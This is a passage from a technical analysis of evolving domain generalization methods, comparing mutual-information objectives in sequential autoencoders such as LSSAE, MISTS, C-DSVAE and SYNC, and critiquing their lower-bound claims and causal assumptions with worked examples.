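An entropy penalty used alone can cause the opposite mistake. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label indicates, with some noise, whether two random bits differ, and a spurious bit copies the label with less noise. The two invariant bits have an entropy of 2 ln 2 and the spurious one only ln 2, so the bottleneck selects the spurious bit. A penalty on I(y;D|z) would exclude that bit because its noise level varies between domains. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) makes the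 same point about coloured digits, where colour has a lower entropy than shape, and also adds a penalty on I(y;D|z).

For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with IRM succeeds whether or not the invariant features contain all the information x has about the label, though the two cases require different assumptions. In practice they penalize the variance of the output, which limits its entropy because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. The combination was less dependable in their experiments than the theory suggests. On a synthetic task like the two-feature example, with three training domains, the error rate was 42% for ordinary training and 45% for IRM, and adding the bottleneck to either reduced it to zero. With six domains, the error rate was 2% for the bottleneck with ordinary training but 43% for the bottleneck with IRM.

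IIB did well on a ten-digit task in which each digit has its own colour in 100% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, while colours in the test domain are random. It reached 74.2% accuracy on the test domain, compared with 71.8% for Ahuja and colleagues' combination, 58.0% for IRM and 11.2% for ordinary training, which is about chance level. The gap between the top two is smaller than IIB's standard deviation of 4.8 points. On seven standard datasets, IIB averaged 64.9%, against 63.4% for DANN and 63.2% for ordinary training. IIB's accuracy can depend heavily on β, the strength of the bottleneck. On rotated digits, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 63.2%, whereas changing λ from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

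Nguyen and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of a bottleneck. They add a decoder and penalize failure to reconstruct x from z, because nobody knows in advance which information a new domain will require. On the same ten-digit task, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 71.0% for IRM and from 71.8% to 75.6% for Ahuja and colleagues' combination. On the original two-class version of coloured digits, it changed accuracy by at most half a point. They also prove that a stricter limit on reconstruction error never makes the domains easier to align and generally makes them harder to align. Splitting the representation partly avoids this tradeoff, because z_t can hold details that the decoder needs and z_c should not contain.

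### Matching the term to the shift

Federici and colleagues tested the criteria on three versions of a coloured-digit dataset. In each, colour predicts a binary label well in the training data but not in the test data. They computed the mutual-information terms exactly from each image's colour and digit, so estimation error does not affect these results.

| What varies between domains | I(z;D) = 0 | I(y;D\|z) = 0 | I(z;D\|y) = 0 |
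|---|---|---|---|
| Only the link between colour and label | Allows colour | Works | Works |
| Also the frequency of each digit | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Also the frequency of each label | Fails | Unattainable | Works |

In the basic version, every domain has the same overall mix of colours, so colour alone satisfies I(z;D) = 0 even though its relation to the label changes between domains. When the frequency of each digit also varies between domains, the digit no longer has a fixed distribution within each class, and a penalty on I(z;D|y) removes both the digit and the colour. The digit's relation to the label is still constant, so the digit satisfies I(y;D|z) = 0 and is kept under that condition.

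The result reverses when label frequencies vary across domains. Take a feature that matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. When the feature is positive, the probability of a positive label is 92% in a domain with 80% positive labels, but only 43% in one with 20%. The probability changes because the label frequencies differ, but the feature's distribution within each class stays the same. The feature therefore still satisfies I(z;D|y) = 0, and anyone who knows the new label frequencies can correct the classifier for them.

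Neural methods that approximate these criteria often did so poorly. IRM, which approximates I(y;D|z) = 0, ended far from the exact solution when digit frequencies varied. A conditional version of DANN, whose domain classifier also receives the true label, approximates I(z;D|y) = 0, but its training was unstable when label frequencies varied. Poor results from one of these methods therefore don't always mean that its criterion is wrong.

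Federici and colleagues also give two conditions under which a penalty on I(y;D|z) protects against concept shift in the test data. The split between training and test data must depend only on the domain and chance, and a feature that is stable across the training data must be stable overall. A split by date meets the first condition. The second is much less certain to hold under drift, since a feature could keep its relation to the label through all 19 training periods of Portraits and lose it in the twentieth.

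### Shuffling the dates

As in ordinary domain generalization, the order of the domains does not affect these terms. Mutual information depends on which examples share a domain, not on the domain's label, so any one-to-one relabelling of D leaves I(z;D), I(y;D|z) and I(z;D|y) unchanged.

Suppose a binary feature agrees with a balanced binary label 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time in five successive periods of equal size. The penalty I(y;D|z) is 0.05 nats, and shuffling the dates so that the sequence becomes 70%, 50%, 90%, 60% and 80% doesn't change it. But the order does change the sensible forecast for the next period. The original order suggests 40%, in which case the classifier should reverse its use of the feature. The shuffled order suggests no clear trend, so the average of 70% would be a reasonable guess. The penalty encourages the encoder to discard the feature in both cases.

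Recording D as a number, such as the year, doesn't solve this on its own. If an adversary predicts the year, its loss could penalize an error of one year less than an error of fifty, which might change how training proceeds. But if the goal is still I(z;D) = 0, reaching it removes all information about the year from z, including the trend.

To represent a trend, the objective must relate each domain to earlier ones. He et al. argue that methods that learn only an invariant predictor neglect either the dynamic causes of the label or the connections between periods. Their method, SYNC, keeps mutual-information penalties but adds a recurrent network that predicts the distribution of each period's dynamic code from the codes of earlier periods, so the predictions depend on the order of the periods.

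## How does a sequential autoencoder separate the two kinds of feature?

A sequential autoencoder treats the domains as an ordered sequence. One part of its code stays fixed throughout the sequence, while the other changes at each step. A recurrent network predicts each new value of the changing part from the earlier ones. Li and Mandt (2018) designed the model for video and speech in *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder*. In a clip of a walking cartoon character, the fixed part should hold the hair and clothes, and the changing part the pose.

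With z_c for the fixed code and z_t for the changing one, the model is

p(x_{1:T}, z_{1:T}, z_c) = p(z_c) ∏_t p(z_t|z_{<t}) p(x_t|z_c,z_t)

Here x_{1:T} stands for all T frames, and z_{<t} for the dynamic codes before step t. To generate a clip, the model draws z_c once, draws each z_t from a distribution that depends on z_{<t}, and decodes each pair (z_c, z_t) into a frame.

The encoder works in the opposite direction, and Li and Mandt tried two versions. The simpler one computes z_c from the whole clip and each z_t from its own frame. The other computes the dynamic codes from the whole clip together with z_c, because an object's shape may affect how it moves. (A later method, *Sequential Representation Learning via Static-Dynamic Conditional Disentanglement* (2024), also lets the static code influence the dynamic ones.)

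Li and Mandt tested the separation on clips of 1,296 animated game characters, holding out 296 for testing. They took z_c from a test clip, drew new dynamic codes from the prior, and used a separate classifier to check whether the decoded character still looked the same. The predicted skin colour changed in 3.98% of cases and the hairstyle in 0.06%. When they instead kept the dynamic codes and drew a new z_c, the predicted action changed in 8.11% of cases. The model used no mutual-information penalty and relied mainly on giving z_t few dimensions, which left little room for anything except movement.

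### From frames to domains

Qin and colleagues adapted the design to evolving domains in their latent structure-aware sequential autoencoder (LSSAE), which replaces video frames with domains. The same character appears in every frame of a video, but Portraits doesn't show the same student in 1910 and 1960, so a single z_c for the whole sequence would have no shared subject to describe. LSSAE keeps the video notation q(z_c|x_{1:T}), but in practice a feature extractor computes a separate z_c for each photograph.

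In this setting, the architecture therefore does not guarantee that z_c is invariant. The two codes differ mainly in their priors. The prior for z_c is the same standard normal distribution in every domain, while an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent network) predicts a new prior for z_t at each step. Suppose the average of some feature drifts from 0 to 2 while its spread stays at 1. Storing the feature in z_c then increases the KL term by ½ · 2² = 2 nats per photograph. Storing it in z_t adds no such increase if the LSTM has predicted the drift. The objective thus favours putting drifting features in z_t. It does not similarly favour putting stable features in z_c, because the LSTM can just as easily learn a prior that stays the same.

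LSSAE has a third code, w_t, for changes in how labels relate to inputs. Qin and colleagues describe it as domain-specific category information, such as the proportion of each class. The code is categorical, and another LSTM predicts its distribution from earlier values. During training, an encoder that takes the labels as input also estimates w_t. A new domain has no labels, so LSSAE uses the LSTM's prediction.

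The classifier receives only z_c and w_t. The dynamic code z_t helps to reconstruct the photograph, which should relieve z_c of the need to store changing details, but it plays no direct part in predicting the label. The classifier is also a single linear layer. If it simply receives the two codes side by side, its log-odds have the form

a·z_c + b·w_t + constant

and a change in w_t shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every photograph in a domain. That could correct for a change in the proportion of women, but it could not reduce the weight on smiles as they become a weaker clue.

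Judging by eye, the dynamic code captured the drift on rotated digits. When Qin and colleagues kept z_c fixed and drew new values of z_t from the predicted priors, the decoder produced the same digit at gradually changing angles. Keeping z_t fixed and drawing new values of z_c produced different digits at the same angle. Image quality worsened for domains beyond the training range.

### How invariant information leaks into the dynamic code

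The decoder receives z_c and z_t together, so it can reconstruct a photograph equally well whichever code holds a given detail. Xie and colleagues argue that a sequential autoencoder can therefore store invariant information in z_t while z_c loses some of it, which is called leakage. Leakage is a problem for LSSAE because the classifier does not receive the information that has moved into z_t. It can also be a problem for a classifier that uses both codes, since the LSTM then has to model a mixture of trends and stable details.

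The KL terms do not prevent leakage. Suppose face shape has two equally common forms. Recording it in either code adds at least ln 2 nats per photograph, because the recurrent prior cannot predict the next student's face any better than the fixed prior can. In a video, the recurrent prior could copy the face from the previous frame, so recording it in z_t would add the ln 2 nats only once per clip, the same as in z_c.

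Qin and colleagues had noticed that the transitions between steps were unstable in training. They suspected that the dynamic encoders were distorting static information to improve reconstruction. Giving the dynamic codes fewer dimensions, which was Li and Mandt's safeguard, did not help enough, and neither did slower learning for the dynamic part. They therefore limited how far the encoder's output distribution may move between neighbouring domains:

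|q(z_t|z_{<t},x_t) − q(z_{t−1}|z_{<t−1},x_{t−1})| ≤ c

with a similar limit for w_t. Training draws equally many photographs from each domain, apparently so that the constraint can compare their codes in pairs. The two photographs in a pair usually show different students, whose face shapes differ at random. A limit on the difference between their codes should therefore discourage z_t from recording face shape.

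However, Xie and colleagues object that the constraint also harms the encoding of z_t and prevents it from capturing complex dynamics. This seems plausible, since smiles also differ between students and the constraint does not distinguish smiles from face shapes. The constraint would also limit the response to a sudden change between domains. Xie and colleagues do not test the objection directly, because they compare LSSAE with their own method, which also differs in other ways, including which codes the classifier receives.

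### The parts of MISTS

MISTS (Mutual Information-Based Sequential Autoencoders) keeps most of LSSAE's structure. Its model for the inputs is the same as Li and Mandt's, with a standard normal prior for z_c and an LSTM prior for z_t. For the labels it adds

p(y_{1:T}, w_{1:T}|z_{1:T}, z_c) = ∏_t p(w_t|w_{<t}) p(y_t|z_c,z_t,w_t)

The label now depends on z_t as well as z_c and w_t. Xie and colleagues justify the change with their theorem that dropping informative features raises the lowest achievable loss.

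A base encoder turns each input into a feature vector. One LSTM then computes z_c, and another computes z_t from the current input and the earlier dynamic codes. The decoder joins z_c and z_t into one vector and reconstructs the input. A third LSTM predicts w_t from its earlier values, and Xie and colleagues describe it as generating a linear classifier for each domain. If w_t sets the classifier's weights, MISTS could reduce the weight on smiles over time or even reverse its sign. During training, another network with a similar structure estimates w_t using the labels, and a KL term pulls the two distributions for w_t together, so the prediction made without labels should come close to the one made with them.

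The training objective has one part for the inputs and one for the labels. As Xie and colleagues write it, apart from small changes in notation, the input part is

L_e = Σ_t { E_q[ln p(x_t|z_c,z_t)] − α(KL_c + KL_t) + β[I(z_c;x_t) + I(z_t;x_t) − I(z_c;z_t)] }

where

KL_c = KL(q(z_c|x_{1:T}) ‖ p(z_c)),  KL_t = KL(q(z_t|z_{<t},x_t) ‖ p(z_t|z_{<t}))

The first term is the reconstruction term. The weight α sets how strongly the codes must follow their priors, and β sets the strength of the three mutual-information terms. These reward each code for carrying information about the input and penalize overlap between the codes. The label part is

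L_c = λ Σ_t { E_q[ln p(y_t|z_c,z_t,w_t)] − α KL(q(w_t|w_{<t},y_t) ‖ p(w_t|w_{<t})) }

where λ sets the importance of classification relative to reconstruction. Training goes through the domains in order, takes a batch from each, and updates all the networks to increase L_e + L_c. The labels therefore also influence what the encoders store in z_c and z_t.

To classify a photograph from domain T+1, MISTS computes z_c and z_{T+1} from the photograph itself, with the encoder for z_{T+1} also using the earlier dynamic codes. The LSTM for w_t predicts w_{T+1}, and the resulting classifier is applied to the two codes. For domain T+2, the process repeats, with the predicted w_{T+1} now part of the history. (The paper defines the encoder for z_c on the whole sequence, and does not explain how it handles a single new photograph.)

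w_{T+1} thus contains the forecast of the label relation. MISTS has to predict what a smile will indicate about gender, but not how much a new student smiles, because the photograph is given as input. This prediction corresponds to the forecast m̂ in the earlier one-dimensional example, where getting the sign right mattered most. The learned prior for z_t influences training but plays no direct part in classifying the new photograph.

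### What the information terms reward

The three mutual-information terms come from *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* (Bai, Wang and Gomes, 2021), whose method, C-DSVAE, separates static from dynamic factors in video and speech without labels. Bai, Wang and Gomes wanted to keep the static factor out of the dynamic code and to prevent a common failure in which the KL terms fall almost to zero and the codes carry hardly any information about the input. C-DSVAE weights the two rewards by β and the overlap penalty by a separate γ, whereas MISTS uses β for all three terms.

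That choice has a consequence which neither paper points out. Both encoders treat z_c and z_t as independent once the input x is known, so their joint entropy given x is just the sum H(z_c|x) + H(z_t|x). Without conditioning on x, their joint entropy is H(z_c) + H(z_t) − I(z_c;z_t). Subtracting the first from the second gives

I(z_c,z_t;x) = I(z_c;x) + I(z_t;x) − I(z_c;z_t)

The right side is exactly the expression that β multiplies in MISTS. With equal weights, the three terms therefore reward the total information that the two codes carry about the input, regardless of how it is divided between them. (If the encoder let the codes depend on each other given x, as in Li and Mandt's fuller version, the right side would gain the term I(z_c;z_t|x).)

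Suppose photographs differ only in face shape, which is stable, and hairstyle, which changes. The two are independent, and each has two equally common forms. The table compares three ways of storing them, with all quantities in bits. The KL cost assumes that each prior matches the overall distribution of its code.

| What the codes store | I(z_c;x) | I(z_t;x) | I(z_c;z_t) | Combined reward | KL cost |
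|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face in z_c, hair in z_t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Face in z_c, face and hair in z_t | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nothing in z_c, face and hair in z_t | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The combined reward is two bits in every row. Copying the face into z_t adds one bit to both the overlap penalty and the reward for information in z_t. The ordinary KL terms discourage the copy because they penalize the face twice. Moving the face to z_t instead of copying it changes neither the combined reward nor the total KL penalty, so neither would prevent this kind of leakage.

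The same pattern appears in the full objective. Each KL term splits into the information a code carries and the mismatch between its aggregate posterior and its prior. Substituting this into L_e for one domain, with the history held fixed, gives

L_e = E_q[ln p(x|z_c,z_t)] − (α − β) I(z_c,z_t;x) − α [I(z_c;z_t) + KL(q(z_c) ‖ p(z_c)) + KL(q(z_t) ‖ p(z_t))]

The overlap I(z_c;z_t) has weight α, whatever the value of β. An ordinary sequential autoencoder, with α = 1 and β = 0, therefore penalizes overlap as strongly as MISTS does with α = β = 1. Raising β only reduces the penalty for storing information. If the extra terms improve separation in practice, it must be for another reason. They might keep the codes from becoming uninformative, for example, or the estimates used in training might behave differently from the exact quantities.

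This pressure also applies to the information that two useful features share because both are related to the label. In the earlier Gaussian example with m = 1, they share about 0.17 nats.

### Where the separation in C-DSVAE comes from

With a separate weight γ, the weight on the overlap becomes α + γ − β, so raising γ increases the pressure for separation and raising β reduces it. Bai and colleagues fixed γ at 1, found that an α of 0.9 or 1.0 worked well on all their datasets, and chose β separately for each dataset. For videos of two moving digits, they set β to 5, which makes the weight on the overlap about −3. If the terms were exact, the objective would then reward the codes for duplicating information.

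Yet C-DSVAE separated the digits from their movements well. When Bai and colleagues kept a clip's static code and sampled new movements, a classifier recognised the original pair of digits 97.84% of the time, compared with 88.19% for Li and Mandt's model. This is probably because training compares each clip with altered versions of itself instead of using the exact values of I(z_c;x) and I(z_t;x). Shuffling or reversing the frames changes the movement but keeps the digits, which can help keep frame order out of the static code. Distorting the colours and shapes keeps the movement, which can help keep appearance out of the dynamic code.

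Two further results support this explanation. With only one of the two kinds of alteration, the recognition rate was 92.02% or 95.25%, depending on which kind was used. On the cartoon characters, the estimated overlap between the codes rose early in training but later fell, even when Bai and colleagues left out the overlap penalty. The alterations provide examples of what should count as static and what as dynamic, which the information terms do not.

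MISTS uses the same three terms, but Xie and colleagues describe no comparable alterations. Some of the video alterations would be hard to apply to Portraits. Shuffling a video's frames preserves the character's identity, but photographs from different decades show different students, so shuffling them would not. A designer would have to decide which changes to a photograph alter its period but not its invariant features.

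### A hidden penalty on domain information

MISTS has no explicit term for I(z_c;D), the information that the invariant code carries about its domain. But it does penalize this information indirectly. Xie and colleagues define the aggregate posteriors within a single domain. If q_D(z_c) is the distribution of z_c in domain D, then averaging its mismatch with the prior over the domains gives

E_D[KL(q_D(z_c) ‖ p(z_c))] = I(z_c;D) + KL(q(z_c) ‖ p(z_c))

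where q(z_c) on the right is the average over all domains. So the mismatch penalty in L_e contains α·I(z_c;D). It pushes z_c towards having the same distribution in every domain, which is the aim of domain-adversarial training as well. There is no equivalent push on z_t, since its prior can move from one domain to the next.

This depends on estimating the information terms separately for each domain, which the training procedure suggests because it takes each batch from one domain. If batches mixed domains, the reward for I(z_c;x) would include I(z_c;D), which would completely cancel the penalty when α = β. How batches are formed could therefore affect whether z_c is invariant, even with the same formula and weights.

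The hidden penalty has the same drawback as an explicit one. When label frequencies differ between domains, a z_c with the same distribution in every domain cannot fully determine the label. MISTS can reduce the damage because its classifier also sees z_t and w_t. MISTS also has no term for I(y;D|z_c), so L_e does not require a given value of z_c to imply the same label probabilities in every domain. A feature like smiling in the earlier example, which stays equally common overall but shifts from women to men, could therefore remain in z_c without penalty from L_e.

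### Why the objective need not be a lower bound

Xie and colleagues also claim that their objective is a valid lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. Bai and colleagues make the same claim for theirs. At α = β = 1, the objective for one domain is

E_q[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = ELBO + I(z;x)

where z stands for the pair (z_c, z_t). This follows from splitting the KL term as before, a step that also appears in Bai and colleagues' own proof. The ordinary ELBO is a lower bound, but adding a positive quantity to it can push it above the log-likelihood.

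In an extreme case, the data consist of N different, equally likely items. The encoder gives each item its own code, the prior makes all N codes equally likely, and the decoder recovers the right item from each code with certainty. The reconstruction term is then ln 1 = 0. The aggregate posterior matches the prior, so the KL term and the whole objective are also 0. But the model assigns each item a probability of 1/N, so the average log-likelihood is −ln N, or −10.5 nats for a collection the size of Portraits (37,921 photographs). The objective exceeds the log-likelihood by 10.5 nats, which is exactly I(z;x). The ordinary ELBO would be 0 − ln N, which equals the log-likelihood.

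The error in the proof occurs near the beginning. Both papers start from a correct inequality:

ln p(x) ≥ ln p(x) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x))

A KL divergence from q(z) averages over codes drawn from q(z), the codes of randomly chosen items. But in the next line, both proofs average over q(z|x), the codes of item x. The result is no longer a KL divergence and can be negative. In the example, the item's own code has probability 1/N under q(z) and 1 under p(z|x), so the substituted average is ln(1/N) − ln 1 = −ln N. Subtracting this negative number raises the supposed bound from −ln N to 0.

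Averaging correctly would give a valid bound:

ln p(x) ≥ E_{q(z)}[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

But this bound would be useless for training. Maximizing it would train the decoder to reconstruct x from the code of a random item, which a good decoder should be unable to do. In the example, the decoder assigns x zero probability given a wrong code, so the right side is minus infinity.

Some choices of weights restore the guarantee that L_e is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. If β ≤ α − 1, the rearranged objective penalizes total information, overlap and mismatch at least as heavily as the ELBO does, so L_e cannot exceed the ELBO. For example, α = 2 and β = 1 give a valid lower bound, though a looser one than the ELBO. C-DSVAE's settings don't meet this condition, since α was at most 1 on the datasets where it worked well and β was at least 0.5.

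The objective may still be useful for learning representations even though it is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood. Someone training a classifier may want codes that carry more information and not care how well the model predicts the pixels of a photograph. But a higher value of the objective is not evidence that the model explains the data better. The bound also can't support Xie and colleagues' statement that MISTS "can effectively identify the latent representations of interest". Even a valid lower bound would not show this, because several ways of dividing the information between z_c and z_t can give the same likelihood.

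### Matching the codes to the prior with a kernel

Qin, Wang and Li (2023), in *Evolving Domain Generalization via Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, took a different route to informative codes. Their method, MMD-LSAE, again has separate modules for covariate shift and concept shift, but it replaces the KL divergence between codes and priors with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. This distance compares two distributions through a kernel k, a function that is large when two points are close together. If z and z′ are independent draws from the distribution of codes, and u and u′ are independent draws from the prior, then

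MMD² = E[k(z,z′)] − 2E[k(z,u)] + E[k(u,u′)]

The first and last terms measure how close together the draws from each distribution are, and the middle term measures how close the two distributions are to each other. With a suitable kernel, such as k(a,b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the result is zero only when the distributions are identical. It requires only samples, so there is no need to compute the density q(z).

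The squared MMD also grows more slowly than the KL divergence when the mismatch is large. Suppose the prior is standard normal and the codes follow a normal distribution with variance 1. If the codes have mean 2, the KL divergence is 2 nats and the squared MMD with this kernel is 0.56. If the mean is 4, the KL divergence rises to 8 nats but the squared MMD only to 1.07. The squared MMD can never exceed 2 with this kernel, so training may get only a weak signal when the codes are far from the prior.

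Qin, Wang and Li prove that MMD-LSAE implicitly encourages high mutual information. This makes sense if the distribution they match to the prior is the aggregate posterior q(z). Each photograph can then have its own narrow distribution of codes, as long as the codes of all the photographs together match the prior. The objective then doesn't penalize I(z;x), just as in MISTS with α = β. If the method instead matched q(z|x) to the prior for every photograph, a perfect match would give every photograph the same distribution of codes, and the codes would contain no information about the photographs.

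The matching also discourages overlap if it treats the codes together rather than one at a time. Suppose z_t is an exact copy of z_c, and both are standard normal. Each code then matches its own standard normal prior, so matching them separately does not penalize the copy. Matching the pair (z_c, z_t) to a prior in which they are independent would penalize it, because the pairs lie on a diagonal line instead of spreading over the plane.

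## How can causes of the label be told from background that follows the same pattern in time?

Caltran's cameras recorded most vehicles by day, so a model trained to detect vehicles can learn to detect daylight instead. It would tend to report a vehicle on an empty road at noon and miss a car at night. He et al. compared maps of the image regions that LSSAE and their own method, SYNC, rely on in Caltran pictures, and judged that SYNC focused better on the vehicles.

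Even a perfect separation of z_c from z_t leaves this shortcut available to the classifier. Daylight changes in a pattern that a recurrent network can learn, so it belongs in z_t, which a classifier like the one in MISTS receives. z_c can contain shortcuts too. Some junctions are busier than others, and their layout hardly changes, so z_c can hold the road layout as well as the shape of vehicles. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026), which studies object detection, gives vehicle colour as another example. Domain-adversarial training removes features that differ between datasets, but it can miss a chance link between colour and class within one dataset.

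### SYNC's causal graph

SYNC starts from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise. The model has two hidden sources: G, which holds information that never changes, and L, which holds information that changes with time. G produces the static factors and L the dynamic ones. Each group contains causal factors, which affect the label, and spurious factors, which do not. Below, a plus sign marks the causal part of a code and a minus sign the spurious part:

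x = f(z_c⁺, z_c⁻, z_t⁺, z_t⁻, noise),  y = g(z_c⁺, z_t⁺, w_t, noise)

L also produces w_t, which SYNC calls the drift factor. It has the same role as in LSSAE and MISTS. The examples in the table are illustrations, since He and colleagues name only vehicles as causal and lighting as spurious.

| Factor | Source | Affects the label? | Possible example in Caltran |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_c⁺ | G | Yes | Outline of a vehicle |
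| z_c⁻ | G | No | Layout of a busy junction |
| z_t⁺ | L | Yes | Headlights, which show mainly at night |
| z_t⁻ | L | No | Daylight |
| w_t | L | Yes | Whether annotators count distant vehicles |

Daylight predicts the label in this graph only because L influences daylight, z_t⁺ and w_t. Once z_c⁺, z_t⁺ and w_t are known, daylight adds no information about the label. The drift factor w_t must be included because daylight would otherwise still carry information about the period, and so about the labelling rule in force. He and colleagues define the optimal causal predictor as one that uses w_t and the causal factors most informative about y, with y independent of the spurious factors given w_t and those causal factors.

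However, a real model never infers z_c⁺ exactly. A car at night may be almost invisible, and darkness then carries some information about whether a car is there. Ignoring darkness lowers accuracy as long as traffic keeps its daily pattern. The earlier argument for keeping dynamic features when their drift is predictable seems to apply to daylight too. SYNC can recover part of this information through w_t, which can encode how common vehicles will be in the next period without using the picture.

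### The training objective

SYNC is a sequential autoencoder like MISTS, but its encoder computes z_c from a single picture. The decoder reconstructs the picture from all of z_c and z_t, while the classifier receives only w_t and the dimensions selected as causal. The code can therefore hold information about daylight that helps reconstruction but doesn't reach the classifier.

Training combines the usual reconstruction, KL and classification terms with three information terms:

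1. Minimise I(z_c;z_t), to separate static from dynamic factors.
2. Maximise I(z_c⁺(t);z_c⁺(t−1)|y), to find static features that pictures of the same class share with the previous period.
3. Maximise I(z_t⁺;z_c⁺|y), to find dynamic features related to the static causes.

SYNC estimates I(z_c;z_t) from small batches and replaces both conditional terms with a contrastive loss, which compares similar and dissimilar pairs. The weights on these terms are mostly small. On Caltran, for example, the penalty on I(z_c;z_t) has weight 0.005 and the contrastive losses have weight 0.002.

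A learned mask selects the causal dimensions. For each code, a small network scores the dimensions. The mask adds random noise to the scores and keeps the top 60%, which is about 19 of 32 dimensions on most datasets. A smooth approximation to this choice, known as Gumbel-Softmax, lets gradients reach the scoring network. The scores depend on the picture, so the selected dimensions can differ between pictures, but the share is fixed. The mask would therefore select 60% of the dimensions as causal even if all of them encoded background. He and colleagues found that 60% worked best on rotated digits and Portraits, and suggest that accuracy improves as the ratio approaches the true share of causal factors, which is unknown for both datasets.

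The mask can also only keep or drop whole coordinates, so it can't separate daylight from headlights if every coordinate of z_t mixes them. The penalty on I(z_c;z_t) doesn't help, because rotating z_t doesn't change the mutual information.

### How independent causes become related

Under the objective, static and dynamic features should have low mutual information overall but high mutual information given the label. The graph allows both. G and L are separate sources, so z_c and z_t are independent, but z_c⁺ and z_t⁺ both affect y, and two causes of the same effect usually become dependent once we know the effect.

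Suppose the label is positive when a picture shows a vehicle's outline, its headlights, or both, and each appears in half of all pictures, independently of the other. The mutual information between the two features is then zero. But a positive picture without an outline must show headlights, so their conditional mutual information given the label is 0.13 nats. In the earlier example of two fair coins, where y depends on whether they match, it is ln 2.

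When z_c and z_t are independent, the chain rule gives

I(z_c;z_t|y) = I(z_c,z_t;y) − I(z_c;y) − I(z_t;y)

The conditional term measures how much more information the two features give about the label together than separately. It therefore rewards context, in the sense used earlier, rather than good evidence alone. In the Gaussian model behind MISTS, z_c and z_t are independent given the label, so the conditional term is zero for every dynamic feature, however useful.

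In the MISTS model the label determines the features, whereas in SYNC's graph the features determine the label. Portraits seems closer to the MISTS model, since a hairstyle does not cause a student's gender. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) argues against committing to one causal structure in advance. It tested IRM and two other methods with a fixed invariance rule on three image collections, and none consistently outperformed ordinary training. Its own adaptive method gained roughly two to four points. Those collections are not ordered by time, and the comparison doesn't show that the fixed methods failed because they assumed the wrong causal structure.

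### What the proofs assume

He and colleagues support the two conditional terms with a proposition and two lemmas. The dynamic half of the proposition says that z_t⁺ shares more information with z_c⁺, given the label, than z_t⁻ does. Its condition is

H(z_c⁺|z_t⁺,y) < H(z_c⁺|z_t⁻,y)

Subtracting each side of the condition from H(z_c⁺|y) gives the conclusion, so the two are equivalent. He et al. consider the condition easy to meet because causal factors are typically more similar to each other.

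The conclusion doesn't follow in the static half, which compares the entropies of two different variables. Suppose that, within each class, the causal feature is a random bit in each period, independent of its earlier value. The spurious feature has three random bits, one of which repeats the earlier causal bit. Given the earlier causal bit, the causal feature has one bit of entropy and the spurious feature has two, so the condition holds. But the spurious feature shares one bit of information with the earlier causal bit, while the causal feature shares none.

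The simplest repair would be to assume that causal features vary at least as much within a class as spurious ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume roughly the reverse in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, which He and colleagues cite in their proof. Chen and colleagues assume that invariant features are "better clustered", meaning that they have no more entropy within a class than spurious ones.

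The static lemma states that maximising I(z_c⁺(t);z_c⁺(t−1)|y) recovers the static causes. Its proof is meant to show that the true causes score strictly higher than a selection in which spurious factors replace some of them. One step relies on spurious factors at t being independent of all factors at t−1, given the period t. In SYNC's graph the same holds for causal factors, because only G connects static factors in different periods. Applying the argument to both kinds of factor makes every selection score zero. The proof reaches a positive difference by assuming again that causal factors are more similar to each other. It also expands a joint entropy incorrectly, as H(A|B) + H(B|A) instead of H(A) + H(B|A).

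The algebra of the dynamic lemma is sound up to the last step, which must show that the missing dynamic causes share more information with z_c⁺ than the spurious factors that replace them do. The proof again relies on similarity here, which comes close to assuming the result. A better argument follows from the graph. If L is constant within a period, z_t⁻ is only noise around a fixed value, so it shares no information with z_c⁺, while z_t⁺ is still linked to z_c⁺ through the label. The dynamic term could then identify useful causes if each period is short enough. The argument fails when a period covers whole days, because L then varies within the period and daylight varies with the traffic.

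Even then, the objective would not exclude daylight. Adding a feature never lowers mutual information, so a representation that keeps the whole image maximises both conditional terms. It also maximises the information about y, the term that He and colleagues say filters out what is irrelevant to the target. Only the mask's 60% limit forces it to leave anything out. An explicit penalty on unneeded information, like the bottleneck of Ahuja and colleagues, would address this more directly.

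### What the contrastive loss rewards

The loss that SYNC uses in practice differs from the conditional terms in the theory. For a picture j, the static version takes one picture k with the same label from the previous period and several pictures i with other labels. It then maximises

ln [e^{s(j,k)/τ} / (e^{s(j,k)/τ} + Σ_i e^{s(j,i)/τ})]

Here s is the cosine similarity between the selected features of two pictures, and the temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The dynamic version compares the dynamic features of j with the static features of other pictures from the same period.

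SYNC draws j and k independently from the same class, so their features are independent given the label. The conditional mutual information of such a pair is therefore exactly zero for every possible feature, and the loss must be responding to something else. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (Tsai, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how pairing examples that share an attribute puts information about that attribute into the representation. In SYNC, the shared attribute is the label. Measuring what two features share beyond the label would require drawing the dissimilar pairs from the same class too, as in the conditional bound of *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021).

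A small calculation shows which features benefit. Each feature is either 1 or −1, the labels are equally common, each comparison uses one dissimilar picture, and τ = 1. The table gives the static loss, which is the negative of the expression above, so lower is better.

| Feature | Average loss | I(now; earlier \| y) |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches the label | 0.13 | 0 |
| Daylight, matches the label 90% of the time in both periods | 0.41 | 0 |
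| Vehicle shape, matches the label 80% of the time in both periods | 0.63 | 0 |
| Same value in every picture | 0.69 | 0 |
| Daylight, one period all day and the next all night | 0.69 | 0 |
| Daylight, matches 90% in one period and 10% in the next | 1.69 | 0 |

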